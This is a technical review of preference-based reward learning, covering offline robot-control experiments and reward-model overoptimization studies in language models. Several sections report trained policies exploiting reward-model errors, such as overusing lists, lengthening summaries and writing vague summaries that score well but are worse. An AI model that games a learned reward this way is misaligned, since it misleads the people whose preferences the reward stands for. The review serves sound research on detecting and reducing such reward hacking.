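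The deleted falling steps also complicate the results of other algorithms. On Walker2d medium, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward, 2.0 with zero reward and the falling steps deleted, and 2.1 with the true reward and the same steps deleted. The missing steps can therefore account for the whole drop, which would otherwise suggest extreme sensitivity to the reward. ATAC's score barely changed when Li and colleagues made the same comparison, so its results are more reliable evidence of how the reward affects performance.

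### Robot manipulation with mixed recordings

Li and colleagues found the same effect in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, they used 110 recordings of a hand-written controller, 100 of them with added noise. On a peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82%, and ATAC with the negated reward 92%. They had changed the environment so that an attempt ended when it succeeded. Without that change, every attempt lasts 500 steps, and they note that the data generally lack the helpful bias.

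*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same three controls on more mixed Meta-World recordings. It tested its own method, which chooses comparisons by their effect on the policy, alongside the ensemble method of Shin and colleagues and the transformer reward of Kim and colleagues. Each method used ten preference labels per task. The scores are normalised returns, so they are not comparable with the success rates above.

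| Task | Zero | Random | Negated | Ensemble, disagreement | Transformer reward | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
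| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE's learned reward clearly matters on Sweep, where no wrong reward came close to its score. On Soccer, the negated reward did about as well as the learned reward, and so did zero reward on Push. A paper that reported only the last column would make the method look equally successful on all three tasks.

Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of wrong rewards to their data. The noisy controller produced all the perturbed recordings in the earlier study but only 50 of the 1,000 in theirs. The other 950 came from a version that took a random action 80% of the time. This explanation fits the theory, because staying within mostly random behaviour does little to accomplish a task. But they also used IQL, while the strongest earlier results came from ATAC and a similar algorithm, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

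Zero reward beat each of the older methods, the ensemble and the transformer, on six of the seven tasks. The ensemble averaged 12.2 over the seven tasks, below even the 17.8 of the negated true reward. With ten labels, a learned reward can evidently be worse than none. One plausible reason is that zero reward leaves the policy free to follow the data, whereas a badly fitted reward consistently favours a particular wrong behaviour.

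### A small average error can still be costly

When the recordings allow several kinds of behaviour, the accuracy of the reward matters because the reward determines which of them the policy follows. Accuracy is usually measured as an average over the data. If ε is the average absolute error of the predicted reward over recorded steps, and C is a policy's state-action coverage ratio, then the average error over the steps that this policy takes is at most C × ε.

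Applying this to both policies in the error decomposition from 2023 gives a bound on the suboptimality per step:

suboptimality per step ≤ (C_target + C_learned) × ε

The bound assumes that the planner finds the policy with the highest predicted return. If every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction m of the data, both ratios are at most 1/m and the loss is at most 2ε/m. A sufficiently small reward error therefore guarantees a good policy when the dataset is fixed and includes every state-action pair.

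But for any fixed average error above zero, some datasets make the guarantee useless. Suppose a robot arm can earn a true reward of 1 per step by holding a banana in the air. In 1% of the recorded steps, it holds the banana against the edge of the plate, which earns 0. The reward model predicts 2 for those steps and is exactly right everywhere else, so its average error is only 0.02. A policy that maximises predicted reward will always hold the banana against the plate, and so earn 1 less per step than it could. If such steps made up 0.1% of the data, the average error would fall to 0.002, but the policy would still lose 1 per step.

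An algorithm that avoids rare actions does not necessarily prevent this. If the arm presses the fruit against the plate in 1% of a million steps, the dataset contains 10,000 examples, enough to learn the outcome accurately even though its reward is wrong.

### Errors from joining trajectories

Offline algorithms that learn values can combine the start of one recording with the end of another. This is how the maze robot of Shin and colleagues learned to travel in circles. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that this ability also makes reward errors more harmful.

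In their example, a machine starts at point 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4, and ends at 5 or 6. The reward model overrates the move from 4 to 5, scoring it at 3 instead of 2. Suppose it is right about all the other moves, which gives these totals for the four recordings and one possible combination:

| Route | True rewards | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 5 | 1 + 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
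| 1 → 4 → 6 | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 4 → 5 | 1 + 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | 1 + 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 (not recorded) | 0 + 2 | 2 | 3 |

From point 1, the best route goes through point 3. A value-learning algorithm instead picks the route through point 4, because that route's predicted return is 3. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions does not help, since the recordings contain both of that route's moves, but never together.

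The labels do not reveal the error either. Tu and colleagues suppose people compared the recordings in four pairs, and the predicted returns agree with all four choices. The total cross-entropy loss is 0.80 for the true rewards in the table and 0.50 for the wrong ones. The loss is lower for the wrong rewards because the recording with the overrated move won both of its comparisons, and a higher reward makes those wins more probable. Fitting the labels more closely would therefore not correct the mistake.

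Small errors also add up faster when a policy can switch between recordings. Suppose two 20-step recordings pass through the same state after every step, all steps have the same true reward, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The larger of two such errors averages 0.056, so a policy that takes the higher-scoring option at each step is overrated by 20 × 0.056, or about 1.1. A policy that must follow one recording throughout is overrated by about 0.25, because positive and negative errors partly cancel within each recording. On average, the first policy would have a higher predicted return than a third recording whose true return was higher by 1.

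In general, the overestimate grows with the number of steps H when switching is possible and with the square root of H when it is not. The gap between the two cases is smaller if errors persist along a recording instead of varying independently from step to step.

### DTR

Tu and colleagues proposed DTR, which limits joining without forbidding it. It starts from a Decision Transformer, a network that imitates recorded actions given the recent states and the *return-to-go*, which is the sum of predicted rewards from the current step to the end of the recording. After training, the user requests a high return, and the network produces actions like those that preceded high returns in the data. In the example, the network would go from 1 to 3, because the recording through 3 has a return of 2.5 and the only recording from 1 through 4 has a return of 0.

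Pure imitation of this kind also misses useful combinations, so DTR adds a value network. The loss for the policy is

policy loss = imitation loss − λ × estimated value of the policy's actions

The weight λ starts at zero and grows steadily during training, so the policy first learns to imitate good recordings and later to improve on them. After training, DTR runs the policy with five target returns, from half to twice the highest return in the data, and takes whichever resulting action has the highest estimated value.

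Tu and colleagues combine rewards from three networks. They rescale each network's rewards before averaging them, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, and call this *ensemble normalization*. On one poor HalfCheetah recording, the unscaled rewards hardly varied from step to step, and rescaling only their average exaggerated the errors along with the differences between steps.

Tu and colleagues tested DTR with the crowd labels of Yuan and colleagues. The averages below cover nine datasets of hopping, walking and running robots:

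| Policy method with learned rewards | Average score |
|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 51.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 67.5 |
| IQL | 73.3 |
| Transformer with a value network | 78.3 |
| DTR without ensemble normalization | 80.3 |
| DTR without the growing weight | 79.6 |
| DTR | 82.9 |

These results support combining imitation with value learning, but they do not show that errors from joining recordings were the main problem. The Decision Transformer joins recordings least, yet it did worse than IQL, so the benefits of joining probably outweighed the harm on these tasks. Most of DTR's advantage over the Decision Transformer came from adding the value network, and its two other changes together added 4.6 points.

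Ensemble normalization raised the average score of TD3+BC from 51.9 to 64.1, but raised IQL's only from 73.3 to 74.2. Its effect also varied between datasets. When added to the transformer with a value network, it raised the Hopper medium-replay score from 84.5 to 95.6 but lowered the Walker2d medium-replay score from 79.3 to 65.4. Rescaling the true reward clearly hurt performance. Normalization therefore helps correct badly scaled predictions but does not improve rewards in general.

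The paper's performance guarantee offers limited support for DTR because it applies to a different algorithm, one that, like FREEHAND, searches for the worst reward function in a confidence set. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that DTR averages its reward models instead.

Tu and colleagues also found a reward error that preference labels could not have exposed. During a 712-step Hopper run, a transformer reward model barely responded to jumping, landing or falling, and its rewards repeated every 200 steps for the first 600. A plain network's rewards followed these movements well. They attribute the error to the labelled fragments, which were all 200 steps long, so the transformer had never processed anything longer. A bonus that depends only on a step's position within the fragment cancels out of every comparison, as does a constant added to every step. This error may help explain why the transformer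 of Yuan and colleagues did so much worse than their plain ensemble on Hopper medium-replay.

### Testing whether the reward model deserves the credit

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as well as the true one before interpreting an offline result. For a learned reward, the test takes two extra training runs, ideally repeated with several random starts:

1. Replace every predicted reward with a constant, such as the average prediction, and train the policy again.
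2. Multiply every predicted reward by −1 and train again.
3. Compare both policies with the original, using the same recordings, algorithm and settings.

If a policy trained on a constant reward scores as well as one trained on the learned reward, the score is not evidence that the reward model works. If a policy trained on the negated reward also scores as well, the data and the algorithm determine the behaviour almost entirely. A learned reward that does worse than the constant harms the policy, as happened on most of the Meta-World tasks with the older methods. If episodes can end early, the choice of constant can change which policy is best, so a reward of zero is also worth testing.

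Li and colleagues also quantify the comparison by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between it and the worst result from a wrong reward. A higher number means that a good score depends less on the reward. With 100 as the best score, the number for ATAC is 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12, on Hopper medium and about 1.7 on HalfCheetah medium-expert.

Tu and colleagues report no such control for DTR, but the earlier experiments provide a rough one. On the same nine datasets, the Decision Transformer of Li and colleagues averaged 68.1 with zero reward and 70.9 with the true reward. The version that Tu and colleagues trained on learned rewards averaged 67.5, so its score cannot be credited to the reward model. For DTR, the evidence that the learned reward helped varies by dataset. Its 90.7 on Hopper medium is below the 94.0 that ATAC reached with zero reward, and its 43.6 on HalfCheetah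 medium is almost the same as the Decision Transformer's 43.0 with zero reward. On Hopper medium-replay, DTR scored 92.5, while no algorithm that Li and colleagues tested with zero reward scored above 65.7. The learned reward probably contributed there, but confirming it would require rerunning DTR with a constant reward.

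## 2023 to 2026: Reward ensembles tested in language models

Offline control tasks make it hard to measure what a reward ensemble contributes, because a policy that stays close to good recorded behaviour can do well even when trained with a constant reward. A language model in training can produce text unlike anything in the labelled data, so errors in the reward soon affect what it writes. This is one reason the largest controlled tests of reward ensembles come from language models.

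### A reward model in place of the person

Measuring overoptimization requires the true reward of many responses, and collecting human judgements of them all would be too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to these labels, optimized a language model against a proxy, and scored the resulting text with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

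Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest predicted reward, leaving the language model unchanged. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. They measured how far each method moved the policy using the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over responses from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under that policy and its probability under the original. For best-of-n sampling, it is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 for 64 responses.

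With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score starting at zero, the best-of-n results followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial gain and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt, and falls back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using tests with up to 1,000 responses, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

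Larger proxies and more labels both gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of labels, so their curves do not show how many labels a new task needs.

Language-model training differs from control in two ways that matter for ensembles. First, the reward model scores a whole response, and people also compare whole responses, so nobody has to work out which step earned the reward. Second, the policy keeps generating new text during training while the labels and the reward model stay fixed. Offline control also uses fixed labels, but it keeps the policy close to the recorded data. The language experiments are therefore a harder test of the reward model than offline control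 normally is, and are closer to the experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model and let a new Atari agent explore freely.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of several reward models into one reward:

- The *mean* is the plain average of the scores.
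- The *worst case* is the lowest of the scores.
- The *variance-penalized* reward is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The rules can each favour a different response. In this example, five reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Scores from the five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Variance-penalized |
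|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 3, 10 | **4.0** | 2 | 9.2 | −0.6 |
| B | 5, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.4 | **3** | 0.64 | 3.08 |
| C | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.64 | **3.28** |

A has the highest mean because of a single score of 10. If that score is a mistake, a policy trained on the mean will learn to exploit it. B has the highest worst-case score, although four of the five models score C higher, so one model that underrates a good response can prevent it from being chosen. C ranks first under the variance penalty, but this depends on λ and on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so the same λ then penalises disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean.

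Comparisons don't determine the constant offset in each model's scores, and this offset can also distort the worst case. Suppose the first model's scores in the table were all 5 lower. That model would then give the lowest score for every response, and the other four would have no effect on the worst case. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each labelled pair towards zero.

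### Noisy labels and a faulty member

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design with a gold model of seven billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. In half of the tests, they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human labellers often disagree about a quarter of the time or more. Most of their ensembles had five members, all trained from the same pretrained language model on the same labels, including the flipped ones. The members differed only in the random initial weights of their final layer and the order of their training data.

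In the main best-of-n test, each reward model had 44 million parameters and chose among up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The ensembles reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than a single reward model did on average, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. None of the three rules led to overoptimization with clean labels, but the mean eventually did with noisy labels, unlike the worst case and the variance penalty.

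Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The worst-case and variance-penalized rewards reduced it but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original language model, prevented the remaining overoptimization. With either reward, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it lowered the final score.

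Disagreement among the ensemble members helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold while PPO maximised the mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean evidently drifted towards responses that only some members overrated, which a variance penalty can discourage.

Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and both usually did better than ensembles of three. This fits the variance formula for averaged errors, in which each added member reduces the variance by less.

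Coste and colleagues simulated human error by flipping labels at random, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an answer because it is long. The gold model's scores served as the true reward, so any such bias in them counted as correct. The experiments could therefore show whether an ensemble handles random noise and limited data, but not biased labels.

### Members with different pretraining

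Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks, summarising online posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They also varied the ensemble members more thoroughly, pretraining five language models with different random seeds at each of three model sizes and then fine-tuning each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A *fine-tuning ensemble* contains five reward models built on the same pretrained model, and a *pretraining ensemble* contains five, each built on a different one.

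The 25 models scored almost the same on ordinary accuracy tests. On summaries, the largest ones correctly predicted 71.4% of held-out preferences on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they did not. Models with similar accuracy on labelled pairs can therefore give quite different rewards to new text.

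The table gives results for best-of-n sampling, with 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers per prompt. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model rated the chosen response above one from the original policy. Eisenstein and colleagues penalised the standard deviation instead of the variance.

| Reward | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Assistant, largest models |
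|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 70.3% | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretraining ensemble, worst case | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Changing the pretraining helped more than changing the rule for combining rewards. The plain mean did best with the largest models, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest models on summarization. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that caution mattered most. Their reward models were smaller, their labels were noisier, and their optimization was much stronger, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt instead of 64, so one faulty ensemble member could do far more damage.

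The larger reward model used to evaluate these results was trained on the same labels as the ensembles and might share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with a separate language model that had not been trained on those labels. It also rated ensembles above single models. The advantage of varying pretraining across ensemble members was statistically significant for best-of-n summaries but not for assistant answers.

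Reinforcement learning produced clearer failures. In the assistant task with the smallest reward models, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's score, although it should have let the policy earn more reward. The score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble. Varying the pretraining across reward models thus reduced the damage considerably, but the policy still overoptimized.

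### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that appeared in the trained policies' answers but not in the labelled data. The most striking was the frequent use of lists. About 8% of the assistant answers in the data contained a list, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After training on the mean of a pretraining ensemble, the policy used a list in about half of its answers. The same happened with three of the five ensemble members when each was used alone as the reward.

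In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post. In the labelled pairs, people had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers. Vague summaries contain fewer statements that could be false, and every member of the ensemble rewarded them.

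An example shows why none of the three rules prevents such errors. Suppose the labelled summaries have one to three sentences and the longer one usually wins. Five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per sentence, and readers in fact dislike anything longer than four sentences. For a summary of L sentences, the rules give these rewards:

| Rule | Reward | Preferred length |
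|---|---|---|
| Mean | L | No limit |
| Worst case | 0.8L | No limit |
| Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 | L − 0.01L² | 50 sentences |

The ensemble members disagree more as summaries get longer, but their shared error also grows. At ten sentences, the mean is 10 and the variance is only 2, so the penalty subtracts just 1 point. A larger λ would shorten the summaries, but it would also penalise every other kind of disagreement more heavily.

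Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but they underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into that region, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five large reward models takes five times the memory and computation of one, and training a policy involves scoring a very large number of responses. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, kept the training of several reward models but merged them into one afterwards. They fine-tuned M copies of the same pretrained model with different settings and data orders, then averaged each weight across the copies:

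merged weights = (weights₁ + weights₂ + … + weights_M) / M

Once the weights are averaged, scoring a response takes one pass through one network. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks normally fails, because two networks can do the same job with their internal units arranged differently. Averaging works here because fine-tuning from a common start keeps the copies' weights close to one another. For added variety, Ramé and colleagues started some copies from earlier checkpoints of the supervised training that precedes reward fitting.

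In a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the outputs. In a network with more than one layer, the scores can differ. For example, a simple network might detect features in its first layer and reward them in its second. If one copy has a weight of 1 in each layer for a certain feature and another copy has weights of 0, they value the feature at 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0, which average to 0.5. Averaging the weights first gives 0.5 in each layer, so the combined network values the feature at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

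With many copies, a feature that each copy learns with probability p is scaled by p when outputs are averaged and by p² when weights are averaged. A feature that every copy learns keeps its full value under both methods, but one that a fifth of the copies learn is scaled by 0.2 under output averaging and by 0.04 under weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues argue that features learned by only a few copies often serve to memorise wrong labels, so weight averaging should reduce the effect of noise more than output averaging does.

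To test this, they flipped 25% of the training labels. The merged model reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the average of two models' outputs did, and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. On clean labels, the two methods' accuracy differed by well below one percentage point.

The effect on trained policies was larger. Ramé and colleagues merged six reward models and used the merged model to train a policy that writes summaries. This policy won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Merging ten models delayed overoptimization further but did not raise peak quality, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate individually. In every case, true quality collapsed if training went on long enough.

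The same large language model produced the training labels and judged the outputs, so the win rates measure agreement with that model, not with people. To limit computation, Ramé and colleagues averaged the outputs of only two reward models. Merging two models worked better than averaging the outputs of two, but the study did not compare the two methods using six models.

Weight averaging also loses two advantages of an ordinary ensemble. A merged model produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise or to use for choosing queries. Its members must also share their pretraining, although Eisenstein and colleagues had found that ensembles with different pretraining work better. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found evidence of the same trade-off in image classification. Classifiers close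 enough to be merged made the same errors more often than classifiers that had reached separate solutions. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every copy relies on the length of a summary, the merged model will probably do so too, because in their formula such a feature has p = 1 and averaging does not weaken it.

### Uncertainty from a single model

A different way to save computation is to estimate uncertainty without any ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used the *embedding* of a response, the list of numbers that the last layer of the reward model turns into a score. If e is the embedding of a new response, their estimate is

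uncertainty = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + the sum of eᵢeᵢᵀ over all labelled responses

where b sets the scale and λI is a small constant matrix that makes M invertible. The square root is also, up to a constant, the standard deviation that a Bayesian linear model would assign to its prediction. It is small when the new embedding resembles many labelled ones. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, 99 labelled responses all have the embedding (1, 0), and λ is 1. M then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one at (0, 1), which resembles nothing in the data, has an uncertainty of b.

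The formula is close to the penalty that Zhu and colleagues derived in 2023, except that its matrix adds up the embeddings themselves instead of measuring how much the two options in each labelled pair differed. If both responses in every pair are polite, for example, politeness counts as familiar even though no label shows how much it is worth. The supporting theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

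Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate with a gold reward model of 13 billion parameters and a proxy of 7 billion. During PPO training, the uncertainty rose with the gap between the proxy and gold scores, on both assistant answers and summaries. For comparison, they measured the disagreement among three reward models of 3 billion parameters each, chosen to match the total size. On summaries, this disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models did not help. Smaller reward models are also less accurate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate.

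Their training method, AdvPO, uses the estimate less cautiously than a method that penalizes each response separately. It searches for the single set of final-layer weights, among those consistent with the labels, that gives the whole policy the lowest average score. Suppose a policy gives one response to each of two prompts, and one reward model scores the responses 0 and 2 while another scores them 2 and 0. Taking the lowest score for each response gives the policy an average of 0, whereas using either model for both responses gives an average of 1. The pessimistic methods of 2023 also evaluated whole policies in this way.

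AdvPO also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of reference responses, as those earlier methods did. On summaries, judged by GPT-4 and human labellers together, it produced the following results:

| Opponent of AdvPO | AdvPO better | AdvPO worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75% | 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 55% | 39% |
| Ensemble of three smaller models, penalty on each response | 77% | 20% |
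| Same uncertainty estimate, penalty on each response | 67% | 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 74% | 17% |

The reference responses evidently account for much of the advantage. Giving them to ordinary PPO as well narrowed AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, and removing them from AdvPO made it clearly worse. On assistant answers, where the references varied in quality, AdvPO was better than ordinary PPO on 31% of prompts and worse on 20%, with the rest tied.

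### Where disagreement follows the error

By 2025, cautious ensembles had become a standard baseline. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of three sizes. They tested ensembles of four proxies with the worst-case rule and with the variance penalty. Most of the methods they compared, including the ensembles, still suffered from overoptimization, as PPO had in Coste and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty.

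They also measured where the reward model goes wrong. They trained it to predict both the reward and the next word fragment in the labelled responses, then used the fragment predictions to find responses containing a fragment that the labelled data do not support. Each test paired a response the policy wrote during its training with one from the original policy. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the new response was supported, about as often as on ordinary test pairs, but on only 58.1% when it was unsupported, not far above chance. Unsupported responses also became more common as the policy's training continued.

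Their remedy resembles offline reinforcement learning. It assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported fragment and leaves other values unchanged, so the policy learns to stay where the reward model is reliable. With this method, the gold score kept rising at all three proxy sizes. The method assumes that the reward model is accurate within the data, so it would not correct a bias in the labels.

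*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem describing which errors a larger ensemble can remove. The paper considers the policy that best balances predicted reward against a KL penalty of weight τ. This policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Small reward errors therefore have large effects when the penalty is weak. Overrating a response by 1 multiplies its odds against a correctly rated one by 7.4 if τ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 if τ is 0.1.

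Suppose the same random procedure trains n reward models independently, and the policy maximises their mean. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the policy's expected true reward approaches a limit as n grows, with a gap proportional to 1/√n. The limit is the expected true reward from training on the average of all the reward models that the procedure could produce. If this average equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble is as good as the true reward. Otherwise, the policy converges to one that is optimal for the wrong reward. When all members learn from the same labels, errors caused by those labels are part of the average, so adding members cannot remove them. The paper contains no experiment with ensembles, but its result fits the lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues reported.

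Disagreement is therefore most informative about errors that come from chance in training, such as the random initialization, the order of the data or a feature that only some ensemble members learned. The growing variance in Coste and colleagues' experiments is the best example. Disagreement is much less informative about errors whose cause the members share, whether that is a bias in the labels, a common pretrained model or the same way of extrapolating.

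Unlike reward models for language, the small reward networks used for offline control in robotics usually start from random weights, so they have no pretrained model in common. The policy also stays closer to the labelled behaviour, so the networks have to extrapolate less. They still share any errors in the labels.

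## 2023 to 2026: Methods that train without a separate reward model

Ensembles reduce some reward model errors by training more models. From 2023, several teams instead trained no separate reward model and fitted the value function or the policy directly to the preference labels.

*Inverse Preference Learning* gives the main reason for avoiding a separate reward model. A two-step method trains up to four networks, and an error in the reward network passes into the value networks and then into the policy. The reward network also has its own settings, such as when to stop training, and choosing them well requires held-out labels. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) add in *Beyond Reward* that a single number per step may carry too little information to express what people want in a complex task. For language models, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* that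 the usual procedure learns a value function after the reward model without any new reward information. They pretrain a value model instead.

### A value function implies a reward

In symbols, the value of an action, Q(s, a), follows the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)

Here γ is the discount factor and V is the value of a state. Rearranging gives the reward that the values imply:

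r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(next state)

For a fixed policy, every value function Q corresponds to exactly one reward function. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) uses this implied reward in the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a reward network's output, so the preference loss depends on Q.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and both steps of fragment A have a Q-value of 5. If the next states are worth 5 and 4, the implied rewards are 0.5 and 1.4, which sum to 1.9. If fragment B's implied rewards sum to 0.9, the probability of preferring A is 0.73. When the person chooses A, training raises Q for the steps in A and lowers it for the steps in B.

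IPL alternates between adjusting Q to fit the labels and moving V towards the value of the best recorded actions, because values that only fit the labels could describe a bad policy. The second step can also use unlabelled recordings. IPL then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q is high compared with V.

Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, and here that constant inflates the values. With γ at 0.99, adding 0.1 to every reward raises every value by 10. IPL adds a penalty on the square of the implied rewards, which keeps them near zero. Without the penalty, the score on Hopper medium-replay fell from 73.6 to 10.4. But the penalty fixes the constant by convention, not from the preference data, so it doesn't solve the problem with tasks that can end early.

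IPL provably converges to the best policy for the best-fitting reward under this penalty. This target is close to the one that the 2023 guarantees showed to be unsafe when people have rarely compared some options. The penalty pulls the reward of a rarely compared option towards zero, whereas a pessimistic method would use the option's lowest plausible reward.

### IPL against a tuned reward network

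*Inverse Preference Learning* compares its method, IPL, with a plain reward network, using the same policy algorithm (IQL) and the human labels of Kim and colleagues for both. Over eight walking, hopping and robot-arm datasets, IPL averaged 79.2 and the reward network 83.7. IPL scored higher on only two datasets, although the paper counts six as equal or better. Most of the difference in averages came from Hopper medium-expert, where IPL scored 74.5 and the reward network 103.0.

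The paper also reports that IPL's results vary less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2 for the reward network, but this difference comes entirely from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay. Without it, the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the reward network.

A test with scripted labels on five Meta-World tasks varied the number of labels. These are the average scores:

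| Method | 500 labels | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward network | 44.0 | 48.1 | 46.3 | 60.3 |
| IPL | 40.7 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 62.6 |

With 500 labels, IPL did slightly worse than the two-step method, which trains a separate reward network. If errors in that network were the main problem, removing it should have helped most when labels were scarce. IPL's clearest lead came with 2,000 labels, mostly from one task on which the reward network did unusually badly. IPL was also only modestly smaller, with about a fifth fewer parameters.

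### Judging decisions by regret

IPL keeps the assumption that people add up the rewards in a fragment. The regret model of Knox and colleagues instead counts how much value each action gives up:

regret of a step = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

The starred values assume that all later actions are optimal. A fragment's regret is the sum of the regrets at its steps, and the logistic function turns the difference between two fragments' regrets into a choice probability. If actions have predictable results, the sum simplifies to the value of the starting state, minus the rewards collected, minus the value of the final state.

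For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two fragments, each two steps long, start five steps from the goal. The agent walks towards the goal in one fragment and away from it in the other, where the last cell contains a coin that gives a reward of 1.

| Fragment | Total reward | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
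| Away, with a coin | −1 | −5 | −7 | 3 |

A person who judged by total reward would choose the coin with probability 0.73, while one who judged by regret would choose the walk towards the goal with probability 0.95.

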